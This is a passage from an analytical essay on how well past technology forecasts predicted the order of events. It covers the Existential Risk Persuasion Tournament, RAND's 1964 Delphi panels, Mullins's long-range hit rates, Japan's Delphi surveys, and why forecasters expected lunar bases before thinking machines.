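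Other surveys from these years gave similar dates for human-level AI. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists an even chance by 2060 from a 2019 survey and by 2068 from *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), which questioned people at three AI conferences in 2018. *Forecasting AI Progress* resurveyed participants in the 2016 survey and found that their median date for machines that outperform people at everything had moved from 2062 to 2076, while their dates for several nearer milestones had moved earlier. The group was small, so the later median could be due to chance. If the change was real, it widened the gap between the nearer milestones and the final one without changing their order.

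Hadshar writes about the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. It brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and could win prizes for doing it well, so they put in far more effort than survey respondents do.

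One question was when a single system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in at most 100 hours of play. The median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. Models met the question-answering and programming conditions within a few years, but nobody appears to have tested one system on all four, so the date is still unknown.

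The forecasters also estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. In a survey after the tournament, they estimated how likely it was that AI would become cheap enough to substitute fully for human labour, and that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year.

| Event | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
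|---|---|---|---|
| System that meets the four conditions | even chance by 2060 | even chance by 2046 | even chance by 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms general intelligence | 20.5% by 2050 | 45.5% by 2050 | 46% by 2050 |
| AI fully substitutes for labour | 13% by 2070 | 25% by 2070 | 20% by 2070 |
| Growth above 15% in a year | 3.8% by 2070 | 16% by 2070 | 15% by 2070 |

The groups agree about the order, though they disagree about nearly every number. This is somewhat encouraging for rankings, but two groups that share a mistaken picture will also share a mistaken order. The question format may have produced part of this order. Hadshar notes that forecasters gave later dates for general intelligence when asked about it directly than when asked indirectly, and the last two rows come from the direct questions.

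Some of the answers contradict each other. The superforecasters gave growth above 15 per cent a 3.8 per cent chance by 2070 but, in another question of the same survey, a 3 per cent chance by 2100. The AI experts gave it 15 per cent by 2070 and 5 per cent by 2100. The chance that it happens by 2100 must be at least as high as the chance that it happens by 2070. People who give inconsistent answers about one such event are unlikely to have a settled view of which of two comes first.

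The tournament's narrower questions have begun to resolve, and the Forecasting Research Institute checked the near-term ones in 2025. The superforecasters' median date for AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, was 2035, and the AI experts' was 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached it in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups had placed the Olympiad well before their more general milestones, and that order has held so far.

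## What collections of checked forecasts and experiments show

Most of the lists scored so far have only about a dozen events with known outcomes, so a dispute over one arrival date can shift a score noticeably. Other researchers have checked hundreds of forecasts, but they nearly always publish hit rates (the share of forecasts that came true at about the right time) rather than scores for the order of events. A hit rate can't be converted into a tau, but it does show how large forecasters' errors were, and the size of those errors limits how accurate their rankings can be.

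### Whether and when

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) found that only two of the nine forecast attributes it examined, the method and how far ahead the forecast looked, had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Experts made the most forecasts that eventually came true, while quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, came closest on the date. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a follow-up by the same consultancy, puts the earlier sample at 300 technology forecasts, which the firm had analysed for the US Defense Department.

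The expert panels behind RAND's 1964 lists were no better at judging whether events would happen than at judging when. Across the science, automation and space lists, they correctly ordered 66 of the 87 scorable pairs in which only one event has happened (76 per cent) and 66 of the 85 in which both have (78 per cent). If they had been better at judging whether events would happen, they should have scored higher on the first group.

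Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than the rest, but they could not explain why from their data. The result for computers agrees with Albright's check of the Hudson Institute's list. The result for robots is harder to reconcile with how late household robots are.

### The long-range sample

Open Philanthropy commissioned the follow-up to see whether these findings held at horizons of ten years or more, and for subjects other than technology. Mullins's team drew 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including the 1964 RAND study, *The Year 2000*, two NASA studies and several United Nations reports. The team could establish the outcome of 435, and excluded the 12 with the largest errors before running its tests.

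A forecast counted as a hit if it was off by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for an event in 2000 would be a hit if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By that rule, 152 of the 423 forecasts were hits, or 36 per cent.

| Method | Forecasts | Event had happened | Hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 78 | 67% | 49% |
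| Qualitative trend analysis | 36 | 69% | 42% |
| Models | 107 | 59% | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 50% | 31% |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 33% | 17% |

Experts came last in both columns of results, so the earlier finding that they are best at predicting whether something will happen did not hold for long-range forecasts. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one RAND study, and all the qualitative trend forecasts came from one NASA study. The quantitative forecasts include 40 United Nations projections of urban and rural population. A growing population eventually passes almost any total a forecaster names, but there is no similar reason to expect that a lunar base will eventually be built. The table therefore compares documents and subjects at least as much as methods.

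The RAND study's low score also depends on how Mullins's team read it. Many of the RAND entries in the team's database come from sketches of the world in 1984 and 2000 in Gordon and Helmer's report. One entry is the forecast that a universal satellite relay system would improve worldwide communication in 1984. Satellites gave global coverage from 1969, so the database records a failure with an error of 15 years. But the space panel's median forecast for global satellite communications was 1968, one year early.

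Three of the 19 database entries from the 1984 sketch count as hits. Nine had not happened when the team checked, and seven count as failures because they happened too early. If a forecast for 1984 counts as correct whenever the technology existed in that year, the score rises from 3 to 10 out of 19. Some of the arrival dates are also odd. For example, one entry was the widespread and accepted use of drugs that control personality, and the database dates their arrival to 1961, when France registered lithium.

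The database lists a forecast year for each entry and an arrival year where there is one, but it can't support a rank correlation because the forecast years hardly vary within a document. Events forecast for the same year have no predicted order to score. Every entry from the 1984 sketch has the same forecast year, and the entries from *Facing the Future*, a 1979 report by the OECD, mostly describe the year 2000. Where a document gave a range of years, the team used the midpoint, so a set of farming forecasts for 1983 to 2000 all fall in the middle of 1991. Pooling the documents would create more pairs, but most would compare unrelated forecasts by different groups, such as one of Africa's population and one of ion engines.

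Mullins also concluded that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. Among the 236 events that had happened, the average one arrived about a year before its forecast date. The calculation leaves out the other 187 forecasts, because an event that has not happened has no error in years. Some of those were for quantities that never reached the forecast level, but others were for events like the lunar base, which is more than forty years late. The balance between early and late therefore comes partly from leaving out the worst delays. Ranking works better for these events, because each one can still be compared with every event that has happened.

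### Beating a random guess

Mullins reported that every method did better than an uninformed guess. The team assumed that a guesser picks any wait from 1 to 36 years and that the event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. The 59 is the longest forecast in the sample plus the largest error left in it. Such a guesser scores a hit 21 per cent of the time. If the team had allowed 100 years, the guesser would have scored 12 per cent, and almost any forecaster would have done better than that.

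The experts' 17 per cent is below the 21 per cent for random guessing. Mullins tested only whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, found that the experts were not, and counted that as beating a guess. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, finds the random benchmarks in both papers unconvincing. Rankings have a sounder random benchmark, because a random order of the same events scores a tau of 0 on average, regardless of assumptions about how long the events might take.

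### What hit rates say about the size of errors

The error model used to score the RAND lists depends on the spread of forecasters' errors. In the earlier worked example, that spread was a guess based on how much the RAND panellists disagreed. Mullins's hit rate provides an independent check because, if the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, each possible spread implies a different share of forecasts within 30 per cent of the wait.

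| Log spread of errors | Where the figure came from | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | the RAND panellists' own confidence | 50% |
| 0.68 | their disagreement in the final round | 35% |
| 1.1 | their disagreement with the effect of feedback undone | 22% |

The observed rate was 36 per cent overall and 37 per cent for technology alone, almost exactly what a spread of 0.68 implies. The match is partly luck, because the sample mixes events with quantities like national income, and when a forecast gave a range, the team scored it against that range. Still, the match makes this middle figure, which the earlier worked example used, the most plausible of the three.

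Under the model, errors also grow in proportion to the wait, and the evidence favours this too. Mullins found hit rates of 34 per cent for forecasts ten years ahead, 34 per cent for those 11 to 20 years ahead and 37 per cent for longer ones. The permitted error grows with the wait, so a steady hit rate means that actual errors grew at about the same pace. Fye and colleagues found shorter-term forecasts more accurate, but their sample included waits of less than ten years.

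Hit rates don't measure how much of the error two events share. Forecasts of fusion and a Mars landing would both miss if each event came thirty years late, but their order would still be right. Both would also miss if one event came late and the other early, and then the order could be wrong.

The same gap limits what can be learned about delays in each field from Mullins's hit rates by subject. Demographic forecasts had the highest hit rate, at 41 per cent, and economic forecasts the lowest, at under 20 per cent. The other subjects were between 29 and 40 per cent, and only economics differed significantly from the rest. But a field in which everything arrives late can have the same hit rate as one in which everything arrives early, and pairs of forecasts that mix two such fields would be badly out of order. Mullins also treats technology as a single subject, so the average hides any difference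 between, say, computing and spaceflight.

### How Japan scored its own surveys

Japan's government later checked whether the topics in its early Delphi surveys had come about. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results for the first five surveys, each checked about twenty years afterward, and the share of topics that respondents had expected to come about in the short term.

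| Survey | Checked in | Realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Short-term topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 24% |
| Second | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 32% |
| Third | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 27% |
| Fourth | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 13% |
| Fifth | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 2% |

The first of the five surveys is the most accurate if only fully realised topics count, at 28 per cent, but the least accurate if partly realised topics count too, at 64 per cent against 68 to 84 per cent for the others. In four of the surveys, more than half of the topics were judged partly realised. This judgment was especially common for topics about the spread of a technology through society, which depends on social conditions and is hard to judge. The later surveys had more such topics than the first.

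The fifth survey gives the clearest evidence about dates. Its respondents had placed most of its topics between 2001 and 2010, so many were due by the time of the check in 2009, but only a tenth had fully come about. This looks like a delay shared across topics, which would be the best reason to trust the order over the dates if the order had been informative. It probably wasn't, because so many topics were forecast for the same decade.

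The respondents may have been able to tell near topics from distant ones. In eight of the ten pairs of surveys, the one with more short-term topics also had more topics realised after twenty years. The RAND panels similarly did well on pairs of one near and one distant event. But there were only five surveys, and their mix of topics also changed in other ways over the same period.

In *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997) examined how respondents' expertise influenced the reliability of the forecasts. They argued that Japan needed to evaluate the Delphi surveys because officials used them to plan research and because Germany and Britain had recently begun similar ones.

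*Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* also sorts the topics by stage: understanding a phenomenon, developing a technology, putting it to practical use and spreading it widely. If forecasters misjudge one stage more than the others, technologies at the same stage may share an error, much as technologies in the same field can. The forecast order would then be less reliable for pairs of technologies at different stages. Testing this would require scoring pairs within and between stages, as the last section did for fields (language, games, mathematics and robotics) in the 2016 survey of AI researchers.

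### Whether the Delphi rounds help

Many of these forecasts came from Delphi studies, and people have argued since the 1960s about whether the repeated rounds improve the answers. The strongest evidence that they do comes from RAND's own experiments of 1968. Dalkey and his colleagues paid students, mostly from UCLA, to answer almanac questions, such as how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. The students did not know the answers but could make informed estimates. After the first round, they saw the group's median and quartiles and answered again.

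Of 220 medians, 89 became more accurate in the second round, 51 became less accurate and 80 did not change. So uneven a split between improved and worsened medians would be rare by chance. In each of the 11 groups, at least as many medians improved as worsened.

Anonymous feedback also did somewhat better than discussion. In one experiment, two groups of five answered half of twenty questions by discussion and half by questionnaire. The questionnaire answers were closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion answers on seven. The only one of these results that involves actual forecasting comes from a study by Campbell, which Dalkey also cites. Graduate students made short-term forecasts of 16 economic indicators. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13, and groups free to use any method were more accurate on two.

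Dalkey attributed the improvement to the students who kept their first answers, who had been more accurate on average than those who revised theirs. When the others moved towards the median, the group's average moved towards the answers of the more accurate students. But how much a student changed their answer depended far more on its distance from the median than on its distance from the truth, and when a group's first median was already close to the truth, a change was more likely to make it worse.

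Critics and defenders of Delphi have mostly overlooked how convergence affects rankings. Dalkey pointed out that if everyone who changes their answer moves to the median, the median stays the same. The quartile range narrows and the panel seems more certain, but the order of the events doesn't change. It can change only if some people's answers cross the median. The convergence that critics find suspicious therefore does little to improve or worsen a ranking.

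In one experiment, students who were given reasons as well as numbers answered no more accurately than students who saw only numbers. Students in the first group whose answers fell outside the middle half wrote down why, and the whole group read a summary before the third round. In the experiment that compared questionnaires with discussion, accuracy peaked in the second round. These results suggest that Gordon and Helmer's third and fourth rounds in 1964, which relied on such exchanges of reasons, may not have made the forecasts more accurate.

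Sackman examined about 150 studies before RAND published his critique of Delphi in 1974. He objected that panellists made snap judgments on complicated questions, that organisers had no repeatable way of choosing experts, and that feedback produced agreement by suggestion. His main complaint was that a Delphi forecast remains suspect until someone ties its questions to outcomes that others can check. Almanac questions have checkable answers, but they are not about the future. Based on a few trials with short-range predictions, Dalkey thought that people estimate almanac facts and future events in much the same way, but he said this needed more controlled tests.

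Sackman wrote that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable. He had not compared Delphi with other methods such as trend extrapolation or simulation. His recommendation that companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until someone had validated it went well beyond his evidence.

Few people took the advice, and defenders of the Delphi method now have studies to cite. *The future of blockchain-enabled tokenization in infrastructure investment and development* (2022), which uses a Delphi study, cites Rowe and Wright, among others, for the claim that properly conducted Delphi studies are more accurate than ordinary surveys. It also cites a 2011 study by Parenté and Anderson-Parenté for the method's reliability. Muehlhauser lists that study among those with too many flaws to teach much about long-range accuracy. *Risk assessment at AGI companies*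 (2023), a review of methods that AI developers might borrow from other industries, calls Delphi potentially fairly accurate but adds that there seems to be only one study of its long-term accuracy.

Yokoo and Koshiba report in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that repeating the questions in a second round of Japan's tenth national survey moved the median date in about a fifth of topics, usually to two or three years later. The range of answers narrowed in about half of the topics. The changes were most common for topics that respondents expected to happen late and for those about putting a technology to use in society.

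Moving late topics later spreads out the forecast dates but keeps near events ahead of distant ones. It could swap topics with close forecast dates, but the forecast order of such topics is hardly better than chance, so swapping them loses little accuracy. One round would probably rank topics nearly as well as two.

### Why past forecasts teach so little, and what a ranking can rescue

Muehlhauser looked for evidence on how accurate forecasts ten or more years ahead tend to be, and gave seven reasons why past forecasting exercises provide little. Scoring forecasts on the order in which technologies arrive addresses some of these problems.

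Forecasts are often too vague to judge, and even for a precise one the facts may be hard to find. Someone forecast in 1980 that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, but Mullins's team had figures only for other years and had to extrapolate. Uncertainty about dates matters less when judging only the order of events. Being unsure of one date by three years is harmless if the next event is fifteen years away, though it matters if the events are close together. Judging only the order does not resolve the ambiguity of a phrase like "general immunisation". Mullins's researchers noted that vaccines against individual diseases had existed since the early 1900s, so on one reading the RAND panel was forecasting something that had already happened. The scores given earlier treat it as something that has still not happened.

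Forecasters also rarely say how confident they are. If half of someone's forecasts come true, that is an excellent result if they gave each a 50 per cent chance and a poor one if they gave each 90. Tau needs no probabilities, but it counts putting a satellite relay ahead of a Mars landing the same as correctly ordering two Japanese topics a year apart. Scoring near and distant pairs separately restores some of the missing information.

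Judging forecasts by their order partly solves the lack of a baseline, because the score expected by chance is easy to work out for an order and much harder for a date, as the 59-year assumption shows. A ranking still lacks the comparison Muehlhauser wanted most, with ordinary educated people or simple trend lines from the same year.

His other three reasons apply fully to rankings. Forecasters seldom had much reason to be accurate, since few of the exercises included a plan to check the results, and they had even less reason to get the order right, because nobody had asked them for a ranking. Almost no study varied its methods in a controlled way, so nobody can say whether the RAND panels did worse than NASA's trend analysts because of the method, the subject or the way Mullins's team copied out the forecasts. It is also unclear how far these results apply to forecasters today, who may have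 had training in judging probabilities and can look up how earlier forecasts fared.

Muehlhauser thinks the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies come closest to avoiding all seven problems. Tetlock asked experts on politics and economics for forecasts covering one to 25 years. Each question had a fixed set of answers, so the score of a random guesser was known in advance. By 2005, when Tetlock published the main results, few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Accuracy had declined towards chance at around five years, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected. But the questions were of the form "will defence spending rise, fall or stay about the same?", which does not test whether experts know which of two events will come first.

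Muehlhauser's ideal is a set of controlled experiments on forecasts at least ten years ahead, which would take at least ten years to produce results. A forecast that one event will come before another can be checked as soon as either happens, so testing such forecasts would give results sooner.

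## Lunar bases before thinking machines: the comparison across fields

The lists of the 1960s covered both spaceflight and computing, so they test whether forecasters could rank events in one field against events in another. Several lists placed people living on the Moon before machines that could think. As of December 2026, nobody lives on the Moon, while AI systems do much of what the forecasters meant by thinking.

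### Forecasts that covered both fields

Gordon and Helmer's space panel expected a permanent lunar base for ten men by 1984. The panel's list puts a crewed Mars landing after the base and just ahead of an item dated 1990, so its median date lies between 1984 and 1990. The automation panel's median date for a machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests was 1990.

These dates come from two different panels. The space panel considered one item about machine intelligence, the use of intelligent, decision-making robots to explore hostile environments. Gordon and Helmer dropped it because the answers varied so widely, reasoning that such robots would develop too gradually to be given a date. If they had kept it, the same experts would have dated both a thinking machine and a lunar base.

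Kahn and Wiener of the Hudson Institute graded innovations in spaceflight and artificial intelligence by likelihood. They listed permanent crewed installations in orbit and on the Moon as very likely by 2000. They considered "true" artificial intelligence less likely, along with substantial installations on the Moon or the planets, and they put lunar and planetary colonies among ten far-out possibilities. A reader would therefore have expected a lunar outpost first, then thinking machines and a larger base at about the same time, then a colony.

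In *Physics Today* in 1974, the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill went further and proposed rotating colonies in space, built mostly from lunar material. The first would house 10,000 people and could be ready in 1988 at the earliest. O'Neill did not predict when any machines would arrive, but AI researchers did. Those surveyed in 1973 expected a robot tutor in the early 1980s, before the colony, and that order proved correct. But the median respondent in Michie's 1972 poll expected human-level machines between 1992 and 2022, after O'Neill's earliest date for the colony. That order now looks wrong, since no more than about twenty people have ever been in orbit at once.

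The Hudson Institute's scenarios still included lunar settlements in the 1980s. Brown (1985), in *Space Ventures and Society*, updated for NASA a study that he and Kahn had published in 1977. In his optimistic scenario, a historian looks back from 2076 on a first landing party in 2004 and twelve people living permanently on the Moon by 2008. A large colony follows at L-5, a point in the Moon's orbit where a structure can stay in place with little effort. A "universal brain" comes up only in the forecasts for the century after 2076. Brown presented a more moderate scenario as the most likely, so the 2008 date is not a median and should not count as a missed forecast.

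### The Moon and the IQ test in December 2026

Eugene Cernan, the last person to walk on the Moon, left it on 14 December 1972, according to Space Daily's *NASA is on track to put humans back on the lunar surface* (2026). NASA now hopes to land a crew in 2028. It plans first to send four astronauts into low Earth orbit in 2027, on Artemis III, to test the systems that later landings will need (NASA, 2026). In October 2026 it had not yet chosen between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). China aims to land a crew by 2030.

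A permanent base is further off. *NASA, Partners Accelerate Lander Development for 2028 Moon Missions* (Beckinger, 2026) describes a long-term presence as part of NASA's plan, and Space Daily places it in the 2030s. The base the RAND panel forecast is therefore at least 42 years late. Nobody has travelled to Mars.

Kahn and Wiener's wording is easier to count as partly correct. A crew has occupied the International Space Station continuously since November 2000, so the orbital half of their "very likely" item came true just before the deadline, but the lunar half has not come true.

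Whether the IQ forecast was correct depends on how strictly one reads Gordon and Helmer's final wording. It required only answers to printed questions, "possibly accompanied by diagrams", so a machine could qualify without understanding the questions.

On the generous reading, the event happened in March 2023, when the Finnish psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT five verbal subtests of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test, and estimated its verbal IQ at 155. The word "possibly" suggests that a test without diagrams would count.

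A strict judge would want a score above 150 on a full test, including diagrams. That is harder to establish, partly because many tests don't go that high. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored 136 on the picture puzzles that Mensa Norway publishes online, but the maximum score on them is 145, and they may have been in the model's training data. Today's best models are much stronger than o3, so even by the strict standard the date is probably no later than 2026.

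Under both readings, the IQ machine comes before the lunar base. The order would be undecided only if a judge required a full, formally administered test and found none.

### Counting the reversals

The table lists the pairs that compare a lunar base or a Mars landing with a machine that had to reason, use language or drive. It leaves out nested events, such as a temporary lunar base, and pairs that the forecasters tied or whose medians could be in either order.

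| Forecaster | Expected earlier | Expected later | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Permanent lunar base, by 1984 | Machine with an IQ above 150, 1990 | reversed |
| RAND | Mars landing, 1984–90 | Machine with an IQ above 150, 1990 | reversed |
| RAND | Permanent lunar base, by 1984 | Self-driving cars, 1990–2010 | reversed |
| RAND | Mars landing, 1984–90 | Self-driving cars, 1990–2010 | reversed |
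| RAND | Translation with correct grammar, 1974–79 | Mars landing, 1984–90 | right |
| Hudson | Permanent lunar installations, "very likely" | "True" artificial intelligence, "less likely" | reversed |
| Hudson | "True" artificial intelligence, "less likely" | Lunar colonies, "far-out" | right |

Five of the seven pairs came out in the reverse order. All five reversals happened because governments stopped sending people beyond Earth orbit, so they are far from independent.

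The best-known pair, the lunar base and the IQ machine, is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the median for the base was 1984, the panels expected it after 20 years and the IQ machine after 26. Under the error model used earlier, with a log spread of 0.68 and a correlation of one-third between different fields, events with those expected waits arrive in the forecast order only 63 per cent of the time, so a reversal was quite likely. Kahn and Wiener were more definite, calling the first list almost certain.

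Both events were late. The IQ machine took 59 years instead of 26, or 2.3 times as long as forecast. If the lunar base had been delayed by the same factor, it would have opened around 2009. The wait for the base is already more than three times the forecast, so some of its delay is specific to it.

The result is less dramatic when the whole space list is compared with the machines. Matching each of the eleven space events scored earlier with the translator, the IQ machine and the self-driving car gives 33 pairs. In 28 of them, the published medians show which event was forecast to come first. The forecast order was right for 19 of these 28 pairs (68 per cent), compared with 80 per cent of pairs within the space list.

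Most of that success came from events that the space programmes had already scheduled. The first four on the list, from the orbital rendezvous to the laser link, had median forecast dates of 1970 or earlier, and all 12 of their pairs with the machines are in the right order. Without those four events, 7 pairs are right and 9 are reversed.

The panel ranked events within its own field, spaceflight, no better than it ranked events across fields. Of the 15 scorable pairs among the seven remaining space events, it ordered 7 correctly and 8 in reverse. The numbers are small, and six of the nine reversals across fields and seven of the eight within spaceflight involve the nuclear engines, the lunar base or the Mars landing.

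A single delay figure describes the record of spaceflight forecasts poorly, since communication satellites came almost on time while the largest government projects never happened. Computing was just as uneven, as electronic credit checks arrived on time but grammatical translation came decades late.

### Apollo's budget

The usual explanation is that forecasters assumed the money for Apollo would keep coming. This fits the timing of the 1960s forecasts. NASA's share of US federal spending peaked at about 4.4 per cent in 1966, between the RAND study and the publication of *The Year 2000*, and had fallen to about 1 per cent by 1975. Brown blamed the public mood after the Vietnam War, when many people wanted the money spent on social programmes instead of "a few moon rocks".

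RAND's experts knew that timing depended heavily on money. The weapons panel, unlike the space panel, was asked for separate dates assuming a crash programme, and for more than half of the weapon systems these dates cut the expected wait at least in half. When Gordon and Helmer asked for a single date with no assumption about spending, the typical quartile range widened because panellists also had to guess whether the government would pay.

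But Apollo's budget can't explain the later optimism, because forecasters kept putting space settlement about a generation away even when they knew the money had gone. O'Neill and Brown both wrote after the cuts. Brown's optimistic scenario had people living on the Moon in 23 years, while RAND's panel had expected it in 20 when the budget was still growing. In a more recent Delphi exercise reviewed by the National Space Society, the experts expected humans on Mars by 2020, and none later than 2030.

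### The price of a kilogram

Later forecasters relied on cheaper rockets instead. In Brown's optimistic scenario, a heavy cargo rocket carries freight to orbit for $100 a pound soon after 1998, and new designs bring the price down to $35 by 2025. A pound on SpaceX's Falcon 9 still costs more than $1,000 at list price, several times Brown's figure even after adjusting for inflation. Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, estimated that the price of launching a kilogram averaged about $18,500 from 1970 to 2000 and stayed fairly steady. It fell steeply only after the Falcon 9 began flying in 2010.

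As a rough estimate, suppose a lunar base has ten residents who each need 5 kilograms of supplies a day from Earth, or about 18 tonnes a year in total. With ordinary chemical rockets, landing a tonne of cargo on the Moon takes roughly seven tonnes in Earth orbit, so the base needs about 128 tonnes in orbit every year. At $18,500 a kilogram, launching that much costs $2.4 billion, more than a tenth of NASA's 2018 budget, not counting landers, living quarters or crew flights. At the Falcon 9's price of about $2,700 a kilogram, it costs some $350 million.

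Minorities on the 1964 space panel raised much the same objection. They put research stations on the nearer planets and a permanent Mars base at least fifty years away because of the logistics.

The number of transistors on a chip, by contrast, doubled about every two years, from 2,300 in Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 to 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 in 2022. At that rate, a program that needs a million times more computing than anyone can afford becomes affordable in about forty years, even if budgets don't grow. A lunar base that costs five times too much remains unaffordable as long as launch prices and budgets stay the same.

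The falling cost of computing explains why a thinking machine arrived and a lunar base did not, but it does not by itself explain why the machine took 59 years. Forecasters in the 1960s had little idea how much computing such a machine would need. They were too optimistic about both fields, but falling costs eventually made up for the mistake only in computing.

### Who keeps paying

A base also needs someone to pay for it every year. The National Space Society's reviewer thought people would probably not set out for Mars until industry had developed the space between the Earth and the Moon, a major political power decided to go, or a billionaire stayed interested for long enough. Brown came to a similar view, because he thought the history of earlier frontiers suggested that the only solid hope for space was that it would return enough wealth, knowledge or power to those who invested in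 it.

Software is easier to fund than a lunar base. Training a large model is expensive, but the developer can then sell it to millions of people at little extra cost for each. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within two months of its release. Customers provide the money, so the work doesn't depend on a legislature renewing its budget.

If this explanation is right, the space projects that were carried out should be those that had customers or needed funding only once, and mostly they are. Telephone companies and broadcasters paid for communication satellites. Voyager 1 and the Pluto probe were public projects, but each was built and launched once and then needed only a small team on the ground. The Shuttle is an exception. It was expensive and had few private customers, yet the US government paid for it for thirty years. The explanation also doesn't account for machine translation.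 Governments and companies were ready to pay for it throughout the period, but for decades nobody knew how to do it well.

### Whether only demand was wrong

A defender of the forecasters could still say that they ranked feasibility correctly and misjudged only what people would pay for. American astronauts landed on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972, so a small base by 1984 was perhaps within reach for a country willing to keep spending. No amount of money would have bought a machine with an IQ of 150 in 1990. Kay draws the same distinction in *The future is not what it used to be*, remarking that automated grocery stores, another Hudson forecast, are technically feasible "but we don't want them".

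This defence changes the question that the panels answered. Gordon and Helmer asked the science and automation panels when each item would be implemented, which for gradual developments meant when its effect on society would stop being negligible. When they meant only feasibility, they generally said so. The item on hereditary defects, for example, begins "Feasibility (not necessarily acceptance)". The lunar base item has no such qualification and refers to a base that has been established.

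Feasibility and demand are also hard to separate, because demand depends on price. American presidents have asked for a lunar base or a return to the Moon more than once. The first President Bush proposed a return to the Moon and a journey to Mars in 1989, and Congress lost interest when estimates reached about $500 billion. His son ordered a return by 2020, and the Obama administration cancelled the programme in 2010 after a review found it short of money and behind schedule. In both cases the politicians wanted the project but not at that price, so it is unclear whether demand or engineering was at fault.

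The Shuttle is a clearer case, because NASA got the money to build it. Planners expected dozens of cheap flights a year, but the fleet never flew more than nine, and each cost far more than promised. This engineering and management failure left the plans of the 1970s without the cheap transport they depended on, so the forecasters of that decade misjudged more than demand. The defence that forecasters were wrong only about demand is stronger for the 1964 panel, whose lunar base depended less on the Shuttle.

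Better evidence would come from forecasts that gave separate dates for a lunar base with and without Apollo's budget. If the space panel had done this, a judge could score only the date without that budget, because no government kept spending at Apollo's rate. Engineering plans from the period with cost estimates would also help. If a plan's estimates for rockets and living quarters matched what similar hardware later cost, that would support the claim that a base was feasible in the 1980s, and large overruns would count against it.

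NASA's present programme may partly test the 1964 panel's estimate of how hard a lunar base would be to engineer. The panel expected the first landing around 1969 and a permanent base by 1984, about fifteen years later. If a crew lands in 2028 and funding continues, the same interval would put a base in operation by about 2043. A base by then would make the panel's estimate look reasonable. A long delay despite steady funding would suggest that the panel had underestimated the engineering as well as the politics. Success would be weaker evidence than failure, because NASA's engineers now have cheaper rockets and far better computers than anyone could have used in 1984. If Congress cuts the budget again, the test will be inconclusive.

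## What the record implies for conditional forecasts about AI

### Dates with and without a crash programme

RAND's space panel gave a single date for its lunar base, but the weapons panel made conditional forecasts, which hold only if some other event happens or a government follows a given policy. Gordon and Helmer asked the weapons panel for dates assuming a crash programme and for dates assuming existing policy continued. In the final round, members gave a single "absolute" date, judging for themselves how likely a crash programme was.

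The panel dated 29 systems under existing policy, under a crash programme, and under a policy it had to guess. For most of the systems, it expected a crash programme to cut the wait by at least half. The typical forecast was 30 per cent less precise when the panel had to guess the policy. Gordon and Helmer measured precision as the inverse of the quartile range, so a range of ten years under existing policy became a range of about 14.

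For a few weapon systems, the absolute date, which allowed for some chance of a crash programme, was later than the date that assumed no such programme, when it should have been the same or earlier. Gordon and Helmer suspected that in the earlier rounds the panellists had tacitly assumed that somebody had already decided to build the weapon. If so, those forecasts had a second, unstated condition.

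Policy can affect the order of events as much as their dates. Suppose a panel expects one weapon in 10 years and another in 18. A crash programme that halved the wait for the second weapon alone would deliver it in 9 years, ahead of the first. The original order would hold only if the programme sped up both. As with the lunar base, a judge can test at most one of the two conditional dates, because a government follows only one policy at a time.

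### The cross-impact method

A forecast can also be conditional on the arrival of another technology, and Gordon and Helmer began working on forecasts of that kind in 1966. Their first attempt was a game called *Future*, which Kaiser Aluminum gave away as a promotional gift. Each card described an event and its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened, and if it did, the back of the card listed how much to raise or lower the probabilities of other events. In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, turned the game into a computer program at the University of California, Los Angeles, and called the procedure the cross-impact method.

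*Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon 1994) describes how later versions of the method work. Experts first estimate the probability that each event on a list will happen by some future year. Then they take the events in pairs and estimate the new probability of one event if the other happens. In one of Gordon's illustrations, event 1 starts with a probability of 0.25 and event 2 with 0.40, and the experts judge that the probability of event 1 would rise to 0.60 if event 2 happened.

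The program converts these probabilities to odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Event 2 raises the odds of event 1 from 0.25/0.75, or 0.33, to 0.60/0.40, or 1.5, a factor of 4.5. To simulate a future, the computer picks events in random order, draws a random number to decide whether each one happens, and adjusts the odds of the remaining events each time. An event's revised probability is the share of many simulated futures in which it happened.

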